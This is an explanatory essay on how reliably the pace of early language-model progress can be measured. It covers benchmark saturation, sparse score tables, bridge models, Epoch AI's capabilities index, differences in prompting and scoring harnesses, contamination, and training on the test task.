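# Measuring how fast early language models improved: thin data, changing tests and what reliable comparison needs

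## What a claim about the pace of early progress requires

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, adjusting the numbers inside it (its parameters) until it gives high probability to the word that comes next. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so a user who wants an answer has to write an opening that an answer would naturally follow. Since 2022, developers have usually trained models further to follow instructions, and the chatbots most people know have had this extra training.

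Between 2019 and early 2023, language models went from research curiosities to mass products. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind most of the models in this history, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a system trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version because it feared misuse. ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reports that the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out that November. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many.

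In early 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, versions of GPT-3 trained further on human feedback, and in April Google described PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. OpenAI used the name GPT-3.5 for several 2022 models, including one that customers at first took for another version of GPT-3. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, and OpenAI has not disclosed its size. "Early" here means before 2023, so GPT-4 falls just outside the period, though most comparisons use it as the end point.

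### Benchmarks and their limited range

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage of questions a model gets right. WinoGrande, a common benchmark for early models, tests whether a model can tell which of two things a sentence refers to. For example, in "The piano would not go through the door because it was too wide", the model must decide whether "it" is the piano or the door. Guessing gets half of these right. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported a best score of 77.7% for GPT-3, compared with 94.0% for people.

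Any such test is informative only over a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from each end of that range. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-2 and its predecessor GPT would both score 0%, although GPT-2 was much better. On WinoGrande, OpenAI's later reasoning models o1 and o3 would both probably come close to full marks. The scores would not show the difference between the two models in either case.

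When models fail nearly every question on a test, their scores are a poor guide to which model is better. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, lists GPT-4 at 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and at 1% on a mock version of a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad. It lists Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, at 82% and 3%. Someone who saw only the olympiad scores would conclude that the small model was slightly better at mathematics than GPT-4, even though both failed nearly every question.

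Benchmark scores plotted against ability typically form an S-shaped curve, flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks differ in how steep the middle is. When it is steep, a small gain in ability adds many points, so models soon reach the flat top, where scores barely distinguish them. A shallower curve separates models over a wider range of ability.

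A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years, which makes it hard to compare models from 2019 with models from 2023. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models have similar scores well below that level, the benchmark has stagnated but is not saturated, and better models may spread the scores out again.

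Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the top scores bunch together with an index S = exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅, divided by the gap's standard error. S approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. They calculate the standard error with the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate. If the two scores on a 10,000-question test are 90% and 88%, the standard error of the gap is about 4.4 points, R is 0.45 and S is 0.82, which they class as high saturation.

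By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied show high or very high saturation, but that count depends heavily on how many questions are entered in the formula. With all 10,000 questions, the same two scores would give an index of practically zero. When they made the same change for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same class. The ranking of benchmarks barely changed, so their data are better evidence about which tests are more saturated than about how many are saturated. The index also doesn't account for closeness to the ceiling, so some of the 29 may be stagnant rather than saturated.

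### Two meanings of capability

Evaluators can't observe a model's capability directly, so they infer it from a list of right and wrong answers. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators mostly do this without saying what they take capability to be, and they set out several possible accounts of it from the theory of human testing. Two of these accounts matter for measuring progress.

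Under classical test theory, capability is the average score. Each observed result is a true score plus random error, and every question counts equally. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly has a capability of 80% on that kind of question. Nearly all published benchmark results rest on this definition.

Item response theory treats capability as an underlying ability, θ, which the evaluator estimates from the pattern of answers. The chance of a right answer to question i is σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ), where bᵢ is the question's difficulty, aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Two models with the same average score on different tests can therefore differ in ability. If every aᵢ is 1, a model that gets half the questions right has an ability of 0 when every bᵢ is 0, but an ability of 2 when every bᵢ is 2.

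Jo and Wilson ran seven open models on eight language tasks. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two of the tasks but a higher estimated ability on the one with harder questions. However, the models mostly ranked in the same order by accuracy and by estimated ability, so the choice of measure seldom matters to someone asking which model is better.

How much better one model is than another depends on whether improvement is measured in average score or in ability. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a score of 87.5% on WinoGrande, which is 9.8 points above GPT-3's best. In average score, a later model would need another 9.8 points, or 97.3%, to make an equal step. Ability can be estimated by rescaling the scores so that guessing earns zero, a correction described in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, and then reading them off a single S-shaped curve for the whole test.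 By that measure, the later model would need only about 93.9%. A model scoring 95% would therefore have made a smaller advance than GPT-4 did in average score, but a larger one in ability.

Estimated ability has no built-in maximum, so it suits long comparisons. But the sizes of its steps come from the assumed curve, and the scores don't require that particular curve.

### Three questions that need different data

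People often mix up at least three questions about the early period: how fast models improved, whether the pace later changed, and whether one generational step, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, was larger than another.

Measuring how fast models improved requires dated scores from a series of frontier models. A frontier model is one that scored higher at release than every earlier model on the measure in use. Counting only these models keeps small, cheap models released later from lowering the trend. Whether a model qualifies depends on the measure. GPT-3.5 scored 81.6% on WinoGrande, below the 85.1% that PaLM had already reached, so it was not a frontier model on that test. But it outscored PaLM on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, by 48.1% to 26.2%.

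The measured rate of progress also depends on the test. In the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the best reported scores with at least one worked example in the prompt rose by 9.8 points on WinoGrande, by 16.0 on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending to a passage) and by 43.1 on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, although OpenAI had also changed how it presented the options on ARC. None of these gains is a general rate of progress. Ho and colleagues instead estimate a rate on a scale built from 38 benchmarks, and get 0.55 units a year for frontier models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. A unit on this scale has no meaning by itself, but 0.55 is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

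It is harder to show that the pace changed, because that requires a rate on each side of some date, with both rates on the same scale and precise enough to distinguish the difference from noise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. It also cites a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Both findings are about 2024, and the index now leaves out every model released before 2023, so a change in its trend cannot show whether progress was faster in 2025 than in 2021.

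Comparing generational steps requires far fewer models. Three are enough, such as GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. But it also requires a scale on which equal distances represent equal improvements, and the WinoGrande example shows how easily a test can fail to provide one. After GPT-4, only 12.5 points remained on that test, so no successor could gain more than that, however good it was. The steps also cover different lengths of time. GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2, and GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, so a larger step is compatible with a steady or even slowing pace.

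### Four conditions on the scores

Answering any of these questions requires scores from the same tests, run under similar conditions, on the model named in the claim, and at enough dates. Early data fall short of all four requirements, often several at once.

Language models have fewer tests in common than one would expect from the number of published results. OpenAI's main table of academic benchmarks for GPT-4 has seven entries, and the GPT-3 paper reports four of them. The other three, HumanEval, GSM8K and MMLU (an exam in 57 subjects), did not exist when GPT-3 came out, so any GPT-3 score on them has to come from a later run.

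To compare models under like conditions, testers must ask the questions in the same way and give the models the same help. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot) and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On WinoGrande it scored 70.2%, 73.2% and 77.7% respectively. GPT-4 scored 87.5% with five examples, which matches none of these settings exactly. Progress between the two models was about 3.5 points a year if measured from GPT-3's few-shot score and 6.1 if measured from its zero-shot score, so choosing the wrong starting score could nearly double the apparent pace.

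The comparison on GSM8K is worse. OpenAI reports 92.0% for GPT-4 and 57.1% for GPT-3.5, but it prompted only GPT-4 to write out its reasoning before answering, and it had included part of the benchmark's training set in GPT-4's training data. Some of the 35-point gap is surely real progress, but the two scores alone are not enough to tell how much.

The condition about the named model sounds too obvious to state, and yet it is easy to break. A "GPT-2" score may come from one of the small versions that OpenAI released before the full one. "GPT-3.5" could be any of several models. Even "GPT-4" is ambiguous: OpenAI took its benchmark scores from the base model, while the public used a version with further training. (On multiple-choice exam questions the two did equally well on average, so the confusion may do little harm there.)

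Later re-runs may test a different model from the original. OpenAI offered customers the original full-size GPT-3 under the name davinci. It announced that from 4 January 2024 it would automatically switch requests for that name to a new model, davinci-002, which OpenAI's *davinci-002* describes as a replacement for the GPT-3 base models. A researcher who reused an old script after that date would have measured the new model and might well have labelled the result GPT-3.

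A claim about pace needs scores from enough dates to check the fit. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so it gives no information about its error. Three points can show a bend but leave no further point to check it against. WinoGrande scores rose 3.9 points a year from GPT-3 (May 2020) to PaLM (April 2022) and 2.6 a year from PaLM to GPT-4 (March 2023), which looks like a slowdown. If PaLM's score were one point lower, a difference smaller than the gap between two ways of prompting GPT-3, the same three models would show progress speeding up.

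## Which scores exist for models released before 2023

A researcher can arrange published scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The table's coverage is the share of cells that contain a score. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A table of that size has 179 × 38 = 6,802 cells, so coverage was about 19%, or roughly seven scores per model. Their main analysis starts in 2023, and including earlier years adds only around 100 scores.

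Coverage is low for recent models too. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 188 mostly recent models on 316 benchmarks and found scores for 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs. They then merged near-duplicates and kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% coverage. Requiring at least 16 scores per benchmark would have raised coverage to 47.6% but left only 53 models. A coverage figure therefore means little without the inclusion rule, and strict rules are especially likely to exclude old models.

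### Why the gaps are not random

Many of the tests came out after the models. Ho and colleagues list release dates for 39 benchmarks, and 23 of them date from 2023 or later. Only four existed when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019: ARC and OpenBookQA (science questions), TriviaQA (trivia questions) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). Ten existed by the time GPT-3 came out, and OpenAI reported results on all of them except ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles. GPT-3 therefore had scores on about as many of the listed benchmarks as was possible in 2020, but these nine make up only 23% of the 39.

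Filling the remaining cells means going back to run an old model on a new test, which few people have a reason to do. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes a particular focus on models that might be at the frontier and a preference for benchmarks that are not yet saturated. Both make sense for following current progress, and both leave old models out. (HELM, a Stanford project that ran many models on the same tests, filled some of the gaps for 2022.)

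Tests also fall out of use. OpenAI ran GPT-3 on 51 tasks, or 22 benchmarks if related tasks are grouped, such as all the translation or all the arithmetic. Epoch AI's current index of 59 benchmarks includes nine of those 22: WinoGrande, HellaSwag, ARC, LAMBADA, TriviaQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA (practical physical knowledge), SuperGLUE (a suite of language tests) and ANLI (whether one statement follows from another). The other 13 include translation, arithmetic, unscrambling words and several reading tests. One of these reading tests, DROP, was among the four of the 22 benchmarks that OpenAI still reported in its main table for GPT-4.

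In the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI reports more than 1,200 scores from testing eight sizes of the model in three prompting settings. That is nearly as many scores as Ho and colleagues had for 179 models, but most of them only allow comparisons between GPT-3 and smaller versions of itself.

OpenAI also dropped four tests that could have been used to compare GPT-3 with GPT-2. It had measured GPT-2 on these text-prediction tests, which were drawn from Wikipedia, and had meant to do the same for GPT-3. It rightly left out the GPT-3 results after finding that the model's training data contained almost all of the tests' text.

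Some companies never gave outsiders access to their early models, so the only scores for those models are the ones the companies chose to publish.

That choice also causes missing scores. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) audits 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and finds that 35% reported no multilingual test. In its table of models against multilingual datasets, 93% of the cells were empty. Readers can't tell whether a developer skipped a test or ran it and left out a poor result. If developers often leave out poor results, the missing scores would be worse on average than the published ones, and the models would look stronger than they were.

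It is unclear how common this is. Ho and colleagues estimated models' ability twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers report and once from benchmarks that none of those developers report. The estimates from the first set were 0.12 units higher, about a fifth of a year's progress at the rate they measured, and the difference was not statistically significant. But they used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, so the result is weak evidence about 2020.

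Epoch AI guards against selective reporting by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad scores alike. This does little for early models. All nine surviving GPT-3 tests are on Epoch AI's list of developer-reported benchmarks.

OpenAI seems to have been fairly candid in 2020, since the GPT-3 paper includes unflattering results. It reports few-shot scores of 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three parts of ANLI, where each question has three possible answers and guessing gets a third of them right. Other developers may have been more selective about which scores they published.

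These patterns matter when estimating missing scores from existing ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that their table over-represents popular models on popular benchmarks, while the usual mathematical guarantees for filling in such tables assume that the gaps are spread evenly. They still predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points, which is accurate enough for deciding whether a test is worth running. But they did so for recent models with at least 15 scores each, and no early model has close to 15 on the benchmarks Ho and colleagues used.

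### Overlap and bridge models

Comparing models also requires overlap, the extent to which the same models have scores on different benchmarks. Overlap can be poor even in a fairly full table. Among the 84 models that Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept, two benchmarks often had only 5 to 12 models in common. They found 42 models with scores on the same four benchmarks, but only six with scores on the same 13. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, used an earlier version of their table with 33.8% coverage and judged that too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to give a good estimate of how the benchmarks relate to each other.

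A small invented example shows the worst case.

| | Test A | Test B | Test C | Test D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model 1 | 40% | 55% | – | – |
| Early model 2 | 60% | 70% | – | – |
| Late model 1 | – | – | 30% | 50% |
| Late model 2 | – | – | 45% | 65% |

Coverage here is 50%, far better than in any of the real tables above, but the scores still don't show whether the late models are better than the early ones. The late models could be far ahead if tests C and D are much harder, or early model 2 could be the best of all if the four tests are equally hard. If a score depends on the gap between a model's ability and a test's difficulty, we can add any number to the abilities of both late models and to the difficulties of tests C and D without changing any predicted score. The scores therefore contain no information about that number, and no statistical method can recover it from them.

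The table lacks a bridge model, which is a model with scores on two benchmarks that lets us compare models tested on only one or the other. Suppose someone runs early model 2 on test C and it scores 15%. Late model 1 scored 30% on the same test, so it is better, at least at whatever test C measures. The new score raises coverage only from 50% to 56%, but it connects the two halves of the table.

Comparing the speed of progress in the early and late periods requires at least two bridge models, at different levels of ability. The early and late tests are like two thermometers with different units. Reading one temperature on both matches the scales at a single point, but a second temperature is needed to work out how many degrees on one equal a degree on the other. In the example, early model 1 would also have to take test C, or a late model would have to take test A or B. Running early model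 2 on test D as well would only check the same point again.

Some bridges, meaning models scored on two tests, reveal little about how the tests compare. GPT-4 is formally a bridge between GSM8K and the mock olympiad exam, but its 1% on the exam shows only that the exam was much too hard for it. When there are few bridges, an error in one of their scores affects every comparison between models that took only one of the tests and models that took only the other.

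In the real record, unlike the example, GPT-3 and GPT-4 have a few tests in common, and GPT-4 shares others with its successors. But comparisons with the early models depend on a handful of tests, all now saturated or nearly so.

### Epoch AI's rules and the models they admit

Epoch AI leaves most models released before 2023 out of its public index, which currently covers 264 models. It also drops every model with fewer than four scores. In the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI explained that it left out older models because the data were sparse and it worried that noisy estimates would mislead people. There was no technical obstacle to including them.

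Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies a stricter form of the four-score rule, requiring at least four of a model's scores to lie between 10% and 90% after an adjustment that sets the score expected from guessing to zero. With examples in the prompt, the smallest version of GPT-3 scored 51.3% on WinoGrande, where guessing gets 50%. That adjusts to under 3%, so it would not count towards the four. A check by Ho and colleagues shows why a minimum is useful. When they included models with fewer scores, the overall results were similar, but more models appeared implausibly strong or weak.

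Epoch AI relaxed its rules to include pre-2023 models with only three scores in an analysis of whether progress had sped up, which covered models through December 2025. The pre-2023 models at the frontier all had at least four scores. Epoch AI still found only two data points for 2019 and 2020, so it started the series in December 2021 to avoid a long gap. GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 are therefore also missing from the extended index.

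The extended table contains nine models dated before 2023, listed here with GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 for comparison. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

| Model | Developer | Date | Outside access | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | Dec 2021 | none | 104.0 | 82.3–109.5 |
| GLaM | Google | Dec 2021 | none | 109.0 | 89.1–116.2 |
| InstructGPT | OpenAI | Jan 2022 | paid service | 104.6 | 80.0–111.7 |
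| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | Jan 2022 | none | 110.0 | 93.9–127.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | Mar 2022 | paid service | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | Mar 2022 | none | 111.0 | 89.9–116.4 |
| PaLM | Google | Apr 2022 | none | 114.6 | 98.9–118.8 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Apr 2022 | download | 87.4 | 63.9–99.6 |
| OPT-1.3B | Meta | May 2022 | download | 50.3 | 10.2–119.3 |
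| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 2023 | paid service | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | Nov 2025 | paid service | 150.3 | 148.8–152.0 |

All nine early models came out within about five months, so the extension adds a cluster at the start of 2022 rather than three or four years of history. Four of them (Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG and GPT-3.5) had the highest score to date at release, though outsiders could use only one of the four. These models account for four of the 17 frontier points in Epoch AI's analysis.

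Epoch AI reports that adding the old data hardly changed the ranking of models. Claude 3 Haiku moved the most, from 97th place to 102nd. This is good evidence that the old scores don't distort the estimates for newer models, but it doesn't show that the estimates for the old models are accurate.

GPT-5.1's interval is 3 points wide, InstructGPT's is 32 and OPT-1.3B's is 109. The top of InstructGPT's interval is 37 points below the bottom of GPT-5.1's, so GPT-5.1 is clearly better. GPT-4 also scores higher than InstructGPT, but the ends of their intervals put the gap anywhere from 3 to 53 points. That range supports the claim that GPT-4 was an improvement but is almost useless for estimating how large the improvement was.

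Even the rough position of OPT-1.3B is unknown. Its interval extends above the central estimate for GPT-3.5, an implausible level for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The likely explanation is that it has very few scores and those are close to what guessing would produce.

The nine early models form 36 pairs, and the intervals overlap in all but one (GPT-3.5 and GPT-NeoX-20B). Two models with overlapping intervals can still have a clear order if they took the same tests, and a reader can find it by comparing their results on those tests. As *Methodology* explains, each interval describes a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have no intervals because their scores are fixed. The early models lie far below both, and much of the uncertainty is probably about how far below the whole group lies.

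The intervals are also lopsided. InstructGPT's extends 25 points below its central estimate but only 7 above, and the intervals for six of the other eight early models also extend further below than above. If the early models were weaker than their central estimates, progress to GPT-4 in 2022 and early 2023 was faster than those estimates suggest. GPT-4's interval also extends further below its estimate than above, though by a smaller margin, which would cancel part of the difference.

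## When two scores on the same test can be compared

A benchmark score depends on both the model and its elicitation, meaning the prompts, examples, tools and computation used to test it. When a later model outscores an earlier one, part of the gap may come from differences in elicitation. Another part may come from the later model's training data, which may have included the test questions or many similar ones.

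### Fine-tuning, examples and written reasoning

Through the 2010s, researchers usually prepared a language model for a benchmark by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on sample questions and answers. With GPT-3, OpenAI left the model unchanged and put a few samples in the prompt. Prompting prepares a model less well than fine-tuning, so comparing a fine-tuned early model with a prompted later one makes progress look slower than it was. On HellaSwag, Brown and colleagues report a best score of 79.3% for GPT-3, below the previous record of 85.6% from a fine-tuned model, so a chart of record scores on that test would leave GPT-3 out.

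Differences in the number of examples usually have the opposite effect. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) pointed out in *GPT-3* that OpenAI had tested GPT-2 with no examples, so the new results reflected both a bigger model and a more helpful prompt. How much the examples help depends on the test. On NaturalQS, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.6% with no examples, 23.0% with one and 29.9% with many. On HellaSwag it scored 78.9%, 78.1% and 79.3%. A correction worked out on one test therefore can't be used on another.

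The wording of the prompt can matter more than the number of examples. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, OpenAI's best figures were 63.2% for GPT-2 and 86.4% for GPT-3, a gain of 23 points. With no examples GPT-3 scored 76.2%, so the examples seem to be worth ten points. But OpenAI had also turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank questions, which made it clear that the answer was a single word. With examples and no blanks GPT-3 scored only 77.8%, so most of the ten points came from the blanks. (GPT-2 had some help too. Its score was 52.7% until OpenAI filtered out very common words that seldom end a passage.)

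Testers can also ask a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This became common only in 2022, so later scores are more likely to benefit from it. When only the later score does, comparing it with an early one overstates progress. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on GSM8K has this problem. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticises a Google blog post from the launch of Gemini Ultra for comparing that model's MMLU score, obtained with written reasoning, with a GPT-4 score obtained without it.

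### From a model's output to a score

Testers have at least three ways to find out which option a model chooses on a multiple-choice test. They can show it the options with letters and compare the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D. They can let it write an answer and check the text. Or they can use the cloze method, in which the model never sees the list of options. The software puts each option after the question in turn and counts the one to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer.

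Long answers are less probable than short ones simply because they are long, so testers who use the cloze method must also choose how to adjust the probabilities. Some take ln P(a|q), where P(a|q) is the probability of answer a after question q, and divide it by the number of characters in the answer. Others divide it by the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Still others use ln[P(a|q)/P(a|u)], where u is the word "Answer:". This measures how much the question raised the probability of the answer, so "whirlpool bath" doesn't score lower than "bathtub" merely because it is a rarer phrase.

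*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) ran 15 base models on ten tests, using both the letter and cloze formats. On the harder part of ARC, the eight weakest models did about as well as guessing with letters but better than guessing with cloze. They could answer some of the science questions but couldn't handle the letter format. The strongest model, Llama 3-70B, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze.

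Using the same method for both models can be unfair. Scoring by answer letters overstates progress because it makes a weak early model look as if it knows nothing, while cloze understates progress by lowering a strong later model's score. Gu and colleagues recommend running both and keeping each model's better score. OpenAI came close to this on ARC, using cloze for GPT-3 and letters for GPT-4. The 43-point gain is defensible under that rule, though it would probably have been much smaller if OpenAI had used cloze for both.

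Published labels often don't specify the method. Llama 3-8B's score on "25-shot ARC-Challenge" is 60.2% on a public leaderboard, which used cloze, and 78.6% in Meta's documentation, which used letters. Gu and colleagues found published ARC scores for Llama 2-13B ranging from 48.8% to 67.6%.

### One model, one test, two scores

The best-known case of this kind is from 2023, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran a public leaderboard for models anyone could download. Users noticed that the leaderboard's MMLU scores for LLaMA, Meta's new family of models, were far below those in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to the evaluation harness, the software that presents questions to a model and scores its answers.

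Three harnesses were in use, all with the same questions and five examples in the prompt. The original code from MMLU's creators compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM, Stanford's software, counted an answer as right only if the model produced the correct letter, so a model that preferred some other word got no credit. The leaderboard used a harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, which at the time compared the probabilities of whole answers, including both the letter and the text after it. The prompts also differed slightly, for example in whether they named the subject of the exam.

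| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B's MMLU score is about 15 points lower on the EleutherAI harness than on HELM, which drops it behind Falcon-40B. GPT-NeoX-20B, the only model here from before 2023, scores seven points higher on the harness. It does no better than guessing (25%) when it has to choose a letter, but clearly better when it is scored on whole answers. The gap between GPT-NeoX-20B and LLaMA-65B, which came out about a year later, is 38 points on HELM and under 16 on the harness, and both are correct measurements of progress on MMLU.

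EleutherAI then changed its harness to match the original code, so the name of the software isn't enough to identify a method either. In a discussion thread on the leaderboard, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, one user reported that a newer version raised LLaMA models' scores by around 5 points on average, because the older one split text into tokens incorrectly. METR, a research group that measures time horizons, has also changed its evaluation software.

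### Different questions under the same name

Some benchmarks exist in several versions. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced a model called T0 and compared it with a version of GPT-3 of about the same size, which had scored 72.5% on LAMBADA. T0 scored 27.8% on the official LAMBADA with the same style of prompt, and 40.5% on the variant that OpenAI had used. Nearly 13 points of the apparent gap therefore came from the choice of variant. Because GPT-3 had been tested on the easier variant, the mismatch made progress look worse than it was. In other cases, a mismatch could make progress look better than it was.

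The GPT-3 paper has a smaller problem of this kind. GPT-3's few-shot score on TriviaQA, 71.2%, comes from a different set of questions from its one-shot score, 68.0%, so the three-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the extra examples.

Testers also save money by using a random sample of a large test. Gu and colleagues sample 1,000 questions from any test with more than 1,500. For a model that scores 80%, this gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. That margin seldom matters for differences as large as those above, but it is more than half the 3.9 points a year that WinoGrande scores rose from GPT-3 to PaLM.

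### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions, so the model may have memorised the answers. OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's data before training, but a bug left some in. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so OpenAI instead measured how much the contamination affected the model's test scores.

OpenAI flagged a question as possibly contaminated if a run of words from it, usually 8 to 13 long, also appeared in the training data. It then compared GPT-3's score on all the questions with its score on the unflagged ones. If memorised answers had helped much, GPT-3 should have scored clearly lower on the unflagged questions.

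OpenAI flagged more than half of the questions as possibly contaminated on a quarter of the benchmarks, and none on WinoGrande. Most scores hardly changed without the flagged questions. OpenAI flagged 43% of LAMBADA, and GPT-3 scored 86.4% on the whole test and 86.0% on the unflagged questions. (The T0 paper gives the contaminated share as 57%, which is the clean share.) Many flags were false alarms. For example, the training data contained the passages from DROP, a reading test, but not the questions about them.

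PIQA was harder to interpret. OpenAI flagged 29% of its questions, and the score fell from 82.3% to 79.3% without them. But the score of a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, fell by a similar amount, so the remaining questions may have been harder. OpenAI couldn't prove this and put an asterisk on the result. The same doubt applies to the whole method, since the unflagged questions might be easier or harder than the flagged ones. Matching exact words also misses paraphrased questions.

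GPT-3's scores mostly pass this check, but the same tests had more chances to enter later models' training data. By 2023, a benchmark from 2019 had been online for four years, and people had copied and discussed it. Contamination therefore tends to overstate progress. Researchers can look for it by writing new questions of the same kind. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) describes such a check on GSM8K, using a new set of problems called GSM1k. Accuracy fell by up to 13% for models in two families, Phi and Mistral.

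### Training on the test task

Even when a test's questions are new, a model can have been trained for that kind of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task in their paper *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. For example, Qwen's developers mixed instructions and answers into the text used to train the base model, and Meta chose the training data for Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures did well on benchmarks. Neither practice is cheating, and the paper doesn't treat it as such. But if newer models get more of this training, a rise in scores may partly reflect better preparation.

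They tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They split the models at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + noise

C is the compute used for training, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. r is the score from guessing, and cₑ is the log of the compute at which models start to beat that score. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead over older models with the same training compute. This lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

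Then they prepared all 56 models in the same way, fine-tuning each on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little. The difference between the groups shrank to half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero.

The lead's disappearance after fine-tuning doesn't by itself prove that preparation caused it, since fine-tuning might erase any difference between models. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned some copies of the older models and left others untouched. The fine-tuned copies led the untouched ones by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' original lead. When all the copies got the same further training, this lead also disappeared.

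They also changed the format of the questions, which helps to separate preparation from contamination.

| Test | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Gap, choosing a letter | Gap, choosing a letter after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (harder part) | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |

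If newer models had memorised the answers, they should have done better in both formats, but they did better only when they had to choose a letter. At equal compute, the newer models were better at multiple-choice exams but apparently didn't know more than the older ones.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also studied emergence, where an ability seems to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Without fine-tuning, older models only began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of training compute. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times less. A straight line relating scores to the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%. GSM8K showed the same pattern. At least some of the suddenness came from models learning the test format late, so an early model's score near the guessing level is poor evidence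 that it lacked the underlying knowledge.

The result is limited as evidence about the early period because only nine of the 56 models date from before 2023 (GPT-J and eight sizes of Pythia), and none of them was at the frontier. The study also compares models at equal training compute, so it doesn't show that models had stopped improving. Models trained with more compute still scored higher after fine-tuning, and developers did use more compute for successive generations. On two harder tests, the newer models kept part of their lead, which fell from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on difficult mathematics problems. The fine-tuning data may have been less suitable for those tests. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro's ten answer options to four, the number in most of the fine-tuning questions, the remaining lead was 1.6 points and no longer statistically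 significant.

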